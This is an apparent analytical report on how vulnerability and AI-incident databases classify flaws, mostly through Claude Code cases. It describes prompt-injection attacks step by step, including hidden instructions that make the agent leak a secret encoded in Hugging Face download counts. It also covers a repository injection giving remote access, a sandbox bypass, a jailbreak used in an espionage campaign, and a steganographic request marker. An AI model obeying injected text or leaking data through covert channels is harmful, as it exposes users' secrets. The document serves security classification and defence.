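The entry recommends several defences, which GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists in full. It rates cleaning user input as highly effective and separating that input from the developer's instructions as moderately effective. Developers can also train the model to ignore malicious input or add a separate component that monitors its output.

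Two examples in the entry show when these defences are likely to work. In one, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by a request for a pirate poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes the poem. The program can easily prevent this by rejecting any input that is not "CWE-" followed by digits. In the other example, a joke-telling assistant has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. The entry suggests telling the assistant to refuse such requests, but warns that only thorough testing and continuous monitoring can confirm that this works. It also suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions. An assistant that reads email is more like the second case, because a legitimate email can contain almost any words, so no simple filter can pick out the malicious ones.

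The mapping notes exclude some cases that people commonly call prompt injection. A jailbreak may need a different type, and so may a case where a product builds a prompt from a third-party source it should not have trusted. The second exclusion could cover much indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document.

Organisations have handled these cases differently. In November 2026, the vulnerability database VulDB assigned a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. That month, CIRCL's page showed only 29 CVE records using CWE-1427. This is a poor estimate of how many prompt-injection flaws have CVE records, because some were assigned other weakness types.

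### The other AI-specific entries

When MITRE released CWE version 4.20 in April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* listed four entries, including CWE-1427. These are the other three:

- **CWE-1039** covers recognition systems that fail to detect or handle altered inputs. For example, someone might put stickers on a road sign so that a car's software misreads it.
- **CWE-1426** covers products that don't properly check what a generative model produces. A program might pass a model's answer straight to a database, even though the answer contains a command to delete records. It entered the list in version 4.15, according to the networking company Cisco.
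- **CWE-1434** covers model settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs, such as a setting that makes a model choose its words too randomly. The CWE Program added it in September 2025.

Version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses across software and hardware, so the AI-specific list may have grown. It also lets entries list stages of AI development, such as training and prompting. CWE-1427 now lists "AI: Training" as one stage at which the weakness can arise, so the entry can apply both to the company that trains a model and to a company that builds a product around it.

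MITRE's wider collection of entries for AI products had 17 weaknesses in April. The 13 general ones include Missing Authorization and Deserialization of Untrusted Data (CWE-502), which covers programs that open pickle files carelessly. Another is Execution with Unnecessary Privileges (CWE-250), which MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency". That phrase is common in discussions of AI agents, but giving a program more power than it needs is an old mistake.

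The working group still finds it hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. MITRE attributes this partly to research that focuses on attacks, and says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from ordinary software weaknesses. Someone who knows only that an attacker tricked the model cannot yet tell which weakness to record.

### One flaw in Claude Code

CVE-2026-54316 is an example of a single flaw that fits many weakness types. It affected Claude Code, which can read files, run commands and fetch web pages. GitHub wrote the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), and chose the types. It published the record on 23 June 2026, before Anthropic became a CNA.

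Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it fetches a page from an unfamiliar site. Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where people share AI models. The approval covered the whole site, so Claude Code could fetch any file there without asking, including files uploaded by an attacker. The approval also overrode a setting that lets users restrict which tools Claude Code may use.

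An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker uploads files to Hugging Face and hides instructions in something that Claude Code will read, such as a document in a software project.
2. Claude Code follows the instructions and reads a secret, such as a password on the user's computer.
3. The instructions make it fetch some of the attacker's files in a pattern that encodes the secret.
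4. Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download. The attacker reads the counts and decodes the secret.

For example, the attacker could create eight repositories and have Claude Code download from only some of them. The eight download counters would then represent one letter of the password in binary. Claude Code never sends a message containing the password, so a program that searches outgoing traffic for it could miss the leak.

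GitHub gave the flaw three weakness types. The software company Red Hat, which ships Claude Code inside one of its products, chose a fourth in its *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). CISA added a short assessment to the official record but no type. The table also includes CWE-1427, which none of these organisations chose.

| Possible type | Why it could apply | Who recorded it | What an engineer might change |
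|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-183, Permissive List of Allowed Inputs | The list approved a whole site | GitHub | Approve only particular pages, or remove the site |
| CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization | The permission check let through requests that it should have stopped | Red Hat | Correct the check so that it applies to these requests |
| CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information | An outsider could obtain private data | GitHub | Limit what Claude Code can read or send |
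| CWE-515, Covert Storage Channel | Download counts could carry hidden data | GitHub | Fetch files through a shared cache, so that fetches don't change the counts |
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | The attack begins with malicious text | None of the three | Separate trusted text from untrusted text, or train the model to resist |

CWE-183 is the most useful of these for repairing this flaw, because it points to the list that Anthropic had to change. Red Hat's choice also points to the permission system but is less specific about what went wrong. CWE-200 mostly describes the result, which is why MITRE discourages mapping to it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, but the record has no details of the fix.

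CWE-1427 could reasonably be left out. GitHub describes the injected text as a condition for the attack, and the CWE entry's mapping notes suggest considering another type when the text comes from an untrusted third party. If Anthropic's only fix had been to make the model better at resisting injections, Hugging Face would still have been vulnerable to the next one that worked.

The opposing argument is that Claude Code can still follow malicious text after one site is blocked, and an attacker may find another way to get data out. A security team that sees only "permissive list" might check its other approved sites but not reconsider which documents it lets the assistant read. GitHub had already chosen three types, so it could have recorded CWE-1427 as well.

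GitLab, another code-hosting company, had a similar flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a page where developers discuss a task. CIRCL shows the record for GitLab's flaw under CWE-1427. Both flaws let an attacker use malicious text to leak private data, but a search for CWE-1427 would find only GitLab's. A researcher who wants to count such leaks has to read the descriptions as well as the weakness types.

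### Types for hidden and malicious functions

CWE covers functions that a developer has hidden on purpose under older, general entries, each of which requires different evidence. The AI-specific entries in version 4.20 don't cover them.

Hidden Functionality (CWE-912) is the broadest of these weakness types. It covers a function that is undocumented, outside the product's specification, and not accessible through any control that users or administrators would easily notice. An investigator has to find the function and compare it with the product's manuals, specification and settings. The developer's motive doesn't matter, so a shortcut for maintenance staff or a game hidden as a joke could qualify. CWE-912 might also fit if the shop's assistant sent its maker each shop's time zone and no document mentioned this.

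Embedded Malicious Code (CWE-506) is a child of Hidden Functionality and covers code that appears to be malicious. To assign it, the investigator needs evidence of what the code does or what its author intended. Code that deletes a customer's files on a certain date would be strong evidence. Secrecy alone would be weaker evidence, since a company may also hide a fraud check so that fraudsters can't avoid it.

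The closest entry to the everyday meaning of "backdoor" is Trapdoor (CWE-510). It covers hidden code that, given a special input, lets someone reach resources without passing the normal security checks. The investigator should be able to supply the input and show what it gives access to. A secret phrase that opens any customer's account would meet this test, but a hidden report of a shop's time zone would not, because it doesn't give anyone access to anything. This difference is relevant to the dispute over Claude Code's hidden marker. Because Trapdoor is listed under Embedded Malicious Code, anyone who calls a function a trapdoor is also classifying it as malicious code.

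Exposure of Private Personal Information (CWE-359) is in a separate branch, under CWE-200. It applies when a product fails to keep personal information from people who have neither explicit authorisation nor the implied consent of the person concerned. It can apply even if the function is not hidden. An investigator could record the data leaving the product, show that the data relate to a person, and check what that person had agreed to. A shop's time zone would probably not count as personal information, but a log of one employee's working hours might.

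These definitions are harder to apply to a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, since no line of code contains it. But MITRE explains in its notes on AI weaknesses that CWE mostly defines a weakness by insecure behaviour, whether the cause is code, configuration or data. On that reading, a planted phrase that makes an assistant hand over an account could count as a trapdoor. The poisoned model that misses tumours fits less well, because the mark that triggers it doesn't give anyone access.

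### Who assigns types since April 2026

NIST's analysts used to add CWE types to CVE records in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), giving readers a second opinion on the CNA's choice. In April 2026, NIST announced that it was limiting this work to vulnerabilities listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in software that meets a federal definition of "critical". Users can ask for detail on other records.

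AI products can fall into any of these groups. A popular assistant that federal agencies use could qualify before anyone has exploited the flaw, but a small open-source agent is less likely to. For products outside the groups, the CNA's weakness type will often be the only one in the record. Anthropic now chooses the weakness type for flaws in its own products, a choice that GitHub made for CVE-2026-54316.

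The CNA is sometimes a third party rather than the vendor. For example, the security company VulnCheck assigned CWE-1427 to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree Solutions whose AI assistant could reveal its hidden instructions. CIRCL's scorecard covers 8,311 VulnCheck records over 180 days, or about 46 a day.

These choices also affect statistics. MITRE compiles an annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from CVE records, and its staff have said that the list's accuracy depends on how well people map those records to weakness types. If vendors describe prompt injections mainly as permission errors, CWE-1427 will look rarer than it is, and companies that use such lists to plan training or testing may give it less attention.

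A second opinion from NIST was not necessarily better than the first. On the ten-point scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the NVD gave CVE-2026-54316 a critical score of 9.1, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.3. GitHub gave it 6.0, using a newer version of the scale. The NVD assumed that an attacker could alter data as well as read them, without any action by the user. Red Hat and GitHub assumed that the attack only exposes data and requires some involvement by the user. GitHub's description mentions only the theft of data, which supports the lower scores on whether data could be altered. Still, the disagreement gives a reader some reason to look more closely at the flaw, which a single assessment would not.

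A weakness type can also be lost when one database copies from another. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces GitHub's description of the flaw and includes both the 6.0 and 9.1 scores, but lists the type as "Unavailable / Other". A Spanish company that sorts its repairs by weakness type would have to look up the type in the original record.

NIST may change its arrangements again. In August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise the NVD. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* with four proposals for rebuilding the wider CVE system. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities.

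## How AI incident databases classify events

AI incident databases sort events by what happened and who was harmed, whereas CWE types describe mistakes in products. Human editors decide what counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models for this. AIID editors would normally keep a security flaw with no known victims out of their incident collection, but AIM has labelled at least two such flaws in Claude Code as incidents.

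### Three definitions

The AIID defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so public allegations and near misses can both qualify. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and it classifies near misses separately as hazards.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, also draws mainly on news coverage. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, report that it holds more than 2,200 incidents. Like the AIID, it lets the public submit incidents for editors to review, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a "sudden" event that comes to public attention as some kind of disruption or crisis and "causes or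 potentially causes harm".

AIAAIC's definition is broader than the OECD's because it includes potential harm, but the word "sudden" in it could exclude some serious cases. For example, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the AIID lists as an incident, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Read literally, AIAAIC's definition fits the political crisis that brought down the Dutch government better than it fits the accusations.

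### From submission to incident in the AIID

The AIID separates source documents from its own account of an event. A "report" is a single source, such as a news story or court filing, and an "incident" is the record that editors write from one or more reports.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions to the database, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so the collection depends partly on the reading habits of a fairly small group.

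Suppose one of them reads a newspaper story about the forty customer accounts stolen through the shop's assistant. Under the guide that Atherton and McGregor revised in October 2026, the story would go through roughly these steps:

1. The contributor submits the article's text, author, date and web address.
2. An editor searches the database for the same event. If it already has an incident record, the editor attaches the article to that record.
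3. If the event is new, the editor decides whether it is an incident, an "issue" (a danger that has not yet led to a qualifying event) or outside the database's scope.
4. For an incident, the editor writes a title and description, chooses a date, and names the developer, deployer, harmed parties and AI system.
5. Editors or outside researchers may add labels from one or more taxonomies, which are sets of categories for analysing incidents.

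The search in step 2 takes more work as the database grows. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds existing incidents similar in meaning to a new report, so that editors can link the report to an incident more quickly.

Editors also have to decide whether a new report describes a known event or a separate one. If the same assistant later lets a thief into accounts at another shop, editors can classify the new thefts as a "variant", meaning a separate event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms. They may instead open a new incident if grouping the two events would hide important differences, such as who was involved or how each shop responded.

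Step 3 often depends on the AI system's causal role. The editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The shop's thefts qualify because the assistant changed the email addresses. If a company collects staff data to train an AI model and exposes the data through badly configured access controls, the event falls outside the AIID's scope because the model did not cause the leak.

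A security vulnerability that nobody has exploited is generally classed as an issue, and it becomes an incident once it leads to harm or near harm for a real target. A researcher's article about the assistant's missing check would therefore be an issue until the first theft or near theft. Under the guide, editors should not count every blocked probe or laboratory demonstration as a near harm.

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) now write more of each record than its founder, Sean McGregor, first planned. His *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that incidents deliberately had no titles, because descriptions change as people learn more and because companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on them. It also explains that the database keeps several reports on each incident because people often disagree about how to characterise it.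 The AIID has since added titles, but readers can still compare an editor's summary with the original reports.

### From news story to label in AIM

AIM automates most of this work. Mengesha and colleagues describe how events enter it, and the published entries show what the software adds:

1. A news-intelligence platform supplies groups of articles, each about one AI-related event.
2. Language models label each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
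3. The software writes a short summary and a reason for the label.
4. The entry also receives tags for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the task that the AI system was doing.

The summary and the reason are both labelled as AI-generated. Each entry also has a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

This method covers far more events. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID. But some of AIM's entries are duplicates. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event published further apart may become separate entries. Reports on an incident often appear months or years later, for example when a court case begins. AIM also includes some "composite narratives", articles about a general pattern rather than a particular event.

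The same researchers searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which six were individual cases. AIM's raw counts therefore rose nearly tenfold, but the cleaned counts are too small to show a reliable trend.

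Both databases also miss most cases of this kind. The researchers used figures from OpenAI to estimate that about four million conversations in 2025 fit their description. Hardly any conversation becomes a news story unless someone is seriously harmed.

Some harms are unlikely to reach either database. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is much more likely to appear in both databases.

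### Two Claude Code flaws with no reported victims

Two AIM entries from May and June 2026 show how its software can treat a risk as if it were harm.

The OECD entry *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* describes flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, which is meant to limit what the tool can access on a user's computer. For more than five months, an attacker could have bypassed the sandbox and stolen passwords or source code. According to the entry, security researcher Aonan Guan discovered the flaws, and Anthropic fixed them without publishing an advisory.

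AIM labels this an incident, with the explanation that "no confirmed exploitation is reported" but the article "treats the risk as real and dangerous". Under the OECD's definitions, a real and dangerous risk is a hazard until it leads to harm. The entry nevertheless has tags for economic harm and for harm to human or fundamental rights.

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* covers a demonstration by researchers at 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. They hid instructions in harmless-looking code repositories. When Claude Code worked on one of them, the instructions could get it to run commands that gave an attacker remote access to the developer's machine. The entry lists no victims, but AIM again classified it as an "incident", citing "direct harm to developers through potential unauthorized access and data exposure". Potential access has not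 yet harmed anyone, so "hazard" would fit better here too.

Somebody may have exploited the sandbox flaws without leaving a trace. The same is true of many serious vulnerabilities, and the hazard category exists for such cases. AIID editors would probably file both cases as issues unless a report identified a real target.

Two entries are too few to show how often AIM makes this kind of mistake. But a researcher who counts its Claude Code "incidents" should read each entry first, because the total can include both flaws researchers reported and break-ins that harmed somebody. AIM's entries may still be useful warnings, particularly when a vendor has not published an advisory.

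### What the taxonomies record

After editors admit an incident, other people or software may classify it in more detail. Four taxonomies are particularly relevant to the AIID.

The **CSET AI Harm Framework** comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Krawczyk and colleagues list four things that annotators must identify: someone or something that suffered harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to the system's behaviour. Annotators then separate tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which people usually cannot observe directly. A broken leg is tangible, while a loss of privacy is usually intangible. Annotators also record whether the harm happened, nearly happened or might happen later.

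The **Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy** covers the technical causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong. If a face-recognition system misidentifies people, for example, the cause might be training data that did not resemble the people it was used on. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", copy the relevant text from a report and explain their choice, so that readers can see whether a cause is established or an expert's guess.

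The MIT causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

The **MIT domain taxonomy** sorts cases into seven broad domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, and 24 subdomains. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the two MIT taxonomies organise 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Their categories therefore come from descriptions of what might go wrong, and may fit actual events less neatly. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses both taxonomies to sort AIID incidents. It also classifies the severity of harm, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026).

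AIAAIC uses its own categories to classify incidents by sector, technology, purpose and effects. An extension of this taxonomy divides harms into nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

### One espionage campaign under four taxonomies

*Incident 1263* in the AI Incident Database concerns a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state reportedly jailbroke Claude Code and used it against about 30 organisations. According to the database's description, Claude Code automated 80–90% of the work, from finding weaknesses to extracting data.

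The database shows only the MIT labels for this incident, and software assigned them. The CSET and GMF labels in the table are illustrations based on the published definitions.

| Taxonomy | Possible or actual labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Actual harm where the intruders obtained data; near miss or potential harm elsewhere | Illustration |
| GMF | Goal: automated hacking. Method: a language model that can use tools. Failure: safeguards that a jailbreak could bypass ("potential") | Illustration |
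| MIT causal | Human; intentional; after deployment | Software |
| MIT domain | Malicious actors and misuse; subdomain "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" | Software |

The MIT subdomain is the least convincing of these labels. Espionage is a form of surveillance, but this campaign consisted of computer break-ins, and the MIT taxonomy has another subdomain for cyberattacks. A researcher who searched only the cyberattack subdomain would miss the incident.

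Choosing "human" as the main cause is easier to defend, because people started the campaign. Someone focusing mainly on who carried out the hacking might choose "AI", but that choice would rely on Anthropic's figure of 80–90%, which outside researchers questioned in some of the 34 reports attached to the record.

The GMF taxonomy is difficult to apply to this case because Claude Code did much of what its users wanted. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* acknowledges that malicious use poses this problem, and suggests that annotators need not apply GMF to every incident. An annotator could reasonably name the bypassed safeguards as the technical failure, or decide that the case is outside the taxonomy's scope.

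Under CSET, annotators would need to decide whether stolen data is a tangible loss. The victim still has the original data, but a company whose trade secrets are stolen could later suffer a financial loss. Annotators would also need to label the targets separately, because the attackers reportedly succeeded in only a small number of cases and a single label for the whole campaign would hide which attacks succeeded.

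The AIID's editors treated the campaign as one incident. Their current guide allows an additional record for one victim if that part of the campaign has, for example, its own date or consequences that would be useful to find separately.

Anthropic reportedly detected the activity in mid-September 2025, but the record is dated 13 November, when the company published its findings. The editors explain this in a note, but a chart of incidents by month would still show the campaign about two months after its detection.

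### How far people and software agree

When labels depend on judgement, it helps to know how often different labellers agree. Mengesha and colleagues tested whether people and a language model agreed on which AIID incidents matched two research questions, one about driverless cars and one about chatbots. Popchanovska and colleagues used entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to study which kinds of response followed an incident, such as lawsuits or product withdrawals.

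| Labelling task | Human labellers | Agreement among people | Agreement between software and people | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents matching the driverless-car question | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 | Cohen's kappa |
| Incidents matching the chatbot question | 4 | 0.68 | 0.81 | Cohen's kappa |
| Responses to incidents | 2 | 0.66 | 0.76 and 0.81 | Jaccard similarity |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels both labellers chose divided by the number that either chose. Scores on the two measures are not directly comparable.

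In all three tasks, the language model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This suggests that a model can be about as consistent as a human labeller, though both could make the same mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues describe their test as only a sanity check. They used one run of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had at most six pairs of human labellers for each question. In one case the model and a person agreed perfectly, which may mean the person had seen the model's answers.

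The software also agreed with people less closely about harm than the overall scores suggest. For the driverless-car question, labellers judged separately whether the incident involved the right kind of vehicle and whether the right kind of harm had occurred. On harm, agreement was 0.80 between people but only 0.51 between people and the software. AIM's choice between "incident" and "hazard" depends on a similar judgement about harm, but neither study tested that choice directly.

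Software can also omit hedges when extracting information from news stories. Popchanovska and colleagues randomly sampled 100 articles from which a language model had extracted 375 statements about responses. A second language model compared the statements with the articles and judged 325 of them (87%) faithful. Most of the unfaithful statements omitted a hedge or the source of a claim, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. In an incident record, leaving out "allegedly" can present an accusation as fact.

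One way to handle uncertainty is to show where labellers disagree. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models independently sort incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope. The paper separates incidents on which the models agreed from those on which they disagreed. The two AIM entries on Claude Code each give a single label and don't indicate how close the decision was.

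That study included 342 incidents from AIAAIC, many of which involved discrimination or deepfakes. The paper treats its counts for such harms as less reliable than its counts for security problems, partly because AIAAIC entries are written like journalism. Many harms also fall outside a security taxonomy. A biased hiring tool, for example, is correctly "out of scope" there, although it could be a clear incident in the AIID.

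*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that better definitions, examples and questions reduced the variation among CSET annotators but did not remove it. The paper attributes part of the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

### The editors' hard cases

The same paper, which Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, describes four kinds of case that editors find difficult.

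Some incidents have no clear start or end. In the Dutch benefits scandal, it is unclear when officials introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. Editors could record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. A single record is easier to find, but it counts the same as the record of a minor collision involving one car.

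Some failures recur many times. For example, a translation system might produce the same gender bias for thousands of users. The AIID introduced variants partly to avoid writing a full record for each occurrence. Repeated car accidents cause a related problem, because reports sometimes group many crashes together without enough detail to tell them apart.

Some harms affect society without an obvious individual victim. *Incident 348* concerns a claim that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It may be impossible to show that any one viewer was harmed. In 2024, the editors decided to include such cases. The 2026 guide seems stricter. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident if a source does not identify specific events. A similar claim might therefore be classified differently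 today, so a fall in incidents of this type could partly reflect the new guidance.

Reporters rarely know which version of a model was running or how its owner had configured it. The developer may not know either, for instance if nobody kept the logs. Causation is even harder to establish, because editors have to judge what would have happened without the AI system. Under the 2026 guide, editors can give a probable answer, but they should not guess the developer's name when a source does not give it.

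Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, since companies can access records that journalists cannot, but it would not help where the evidence no longer exists.

### Several taxonomies or one?

The AIID has no official taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues trace this to McGregor's 2021 argument that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. A safety engineer may want to know why a system failed, while a regulator may want to know who was harmed. If the database had to choose between GMF and CSET, one of these readers would lose useful information.

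Sidhu and colleagues largely agree. They consider competing definitions of "incident" a more serious problem than competing taxonomies, because a legal definition determines who must report. Taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions.

*Incident 1263* supports using both the GMF taxonomy and the MIT causal taxonomy. The GMF label concerns Claude Code's safeguards, while the MIT label records that people misused the tool. Both are relevant to preventing another attack, so neither label could replace the other.

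Nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. In 2024, the AIID held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Krawczyk and colleagues found in 2026 that most records still had only basic information, such as a title, date and description.

These gaps limit what researchers can learn by combining taxonomies. For example, finding out which technical failures most often lead to physical injury requires incidents with both GMF and CSET labels, and in 2024 there could have been at most 188 of them. Unless annotators chose those incidents at random, the results might not apply to the rest of the database.

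Replacing the existing taxonomies with a single one would make comparisons easier, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on older technology could put most new incidents under "other". Its owners could update the categories, but then figures from different years would no longer be comparable.

Software could label every incident cheaply, though the MIT subdomain for *Incident 1263* shows that someone needs to check the results. As a practical compromise, people could label a random sample of incidents under each taxonomy. Researchers could then use the sample to estimate how common different harms and causes are across the database, and to measure how often the software is wrong.

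## National databases and the Claude Code "backdoor" warning

Several governments run their own vulnerability databases, which officials can use to warn the public about a product without following the CVE Program's rules. On 8 July 2026, China's industry ministry used its platform, the NVDB, to warn that Anthropic's Claude Code contained a "security backdoor". The warning concerned a function that secretly marked some users' requests to show whether those users had links to China. An Anthropic engineer had described the function a week earlier as an experiment to prevent abuse.

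### Three Chinese databases and a European one

China has three national vulnerability databases with similar names:

- The **NVDB** belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its Chinese name means "Cybersecurity Threat and Vulnerability Information Sharing Platform". The Taiwanese site TechNews (2026) gives another name, the Common Network-product Vulnerability DataBase, which is closer to the abbreviation.
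- The **CNVD**, or China National Vulnerability Database, works with the regional branches of CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. CNVD's weekly report (2025) for 6–12 January lists 260 new flaws, 131 of them of high severity. That week the branches checked and dealt with 557 cases affecting important local organisations.
- The **CNNVD**, or China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security, belongs to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Outside researchers widely regard the centre as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

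English-language reports sometimes mix up the names. *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) abbreviates the NVDB as "CNVDB", which looks more like the CNVD.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It mostly gathers public information from CVE records, vendors and national response teams, and gives the matching CVE number where there is one. Reporting a flaw to it is voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately requires manufacturers to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. In China, a vendor has to report a flaw to the ministry even if nobody has exploited it.

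### What China's 2021 rules require

This duty comes from rules that MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued on 12 July 2021. They took effect on 1 September that year, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). According to a law-firm note by Duan and Xie (2021), the Cyberspace Administration coordinates supervision, MIIT manages vulnerabilities overall and supervises the telecoms and internet industries, and the Ministry of Public Security pursues people who use vulnerabilities to commit crimes.

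Suppose that a Chinese company had made the shop assistant that changes email addresses without checking who is asking. The rules would work roughly as follows:

1. The company must keep a channel open for reports of flaws and store a log of them for at least six months.
2. A researcher who finds the missing check may report it to the company. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) quotes the relevant article, which only "encourages" outsiders to do so.
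3. The company must report the flaw to MIIT within two days, as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* explains.
4. The company must fix the flaw and help its customers protect themselves.
5. Platforms that publish vulnerabilities must generally wait until there is a way to fix the flaw, and must leave out the details. During important events, they also need government approval.

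Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products*, another law-firm summary, describes these limits on publication, as well as fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for suppliers that fail to fix or report a flaw.

Summaries of the rules disagree about who has to make the two-day report. The Record says vendors do. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies the duty to network operators. The description of a Lawfare podcast applies it to researchers, which seems inconsistent with an article of the rules that only encourages outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The Record also says another article makes it illegal to collect, sell or publish information about vulnerabilities. The Chinese version of Duan and Xie's note says that nobody may do these things "illegally" (非法). Without that word, the article would ban most security research.

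Critics object mainly to the short deadline. A vendor often needs more than two days to write and test a fix, so officials may learn of a flaw while attackers can still use it. Lawfare describes the rules as helping the state stockpile flaws for offensive operations. Early notice would also help officials protect Chinese networks, and the text of the rule is compatible with both purposes.

The two-day deadline probably had little to do with the Claude Code warning. The function was already public when the ministry acted, and Anthropic does not offer Claude Code in China, so it is unclear whether the company would count as a supplier. The ministry's notice does not mention the 2021 rules.

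### Why Anthropic wanted to find resellers

Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled organisations from Claude in September 2025. Many people in China kept using it through resellers, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that each new control led to new workarounds. Some resellers run "transfer stations", which Lawfare describes as servers that pass requests between Chinese users and Anthropic while hiding where the requests came from. Their customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies.

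Anthropic was most concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious in isolation, so Anthropic had reason to look for signs that linked accounts to a common source.

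### How the marker worked

Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic's server. Users can choose a different server by changing the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. Resellers rely on this setting, but it also has ordinary uses. The internet company Cloudflare, for instance, tells its customers to change it so their requests go through Cloudflare's gateway.

An independent developer published the code behind the marker on 30 June 2026. According to Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, version 2.1.196 did the following:

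1. It checked whether the user had set a server address other than Anthropic's. If not, it wrote the date normally and stopped.
2. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China.
3. It compared the server address with a list of domains, including those of Chinese technology companies and Claude resellers.
4. It searched the address for 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot".
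5. It recorded the results in the punctuation of one sentence, "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

Claude Code put that sentence in the system prompt, the background text that goes to the model along with the user's request. If the time zone was Chinese, the hyphens in the date became slashes. The server address determined the apostrophe:

| Address on the domain list? | Keyword in the address? | Character used in "Today's" |
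|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ordinary apostrophe |
| Yes | No | Curly apostrophe |
| No | Yes | Modifier letter apostrophe |
| Yes | Yes | Modifier letter prime |

Most people would not notice these differences on a screen, but a computer stores each character as a different code. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking material is called steganography. Claude Code also stored the two lists in lightly scrambled form, so a simple text search of the program would not find them.

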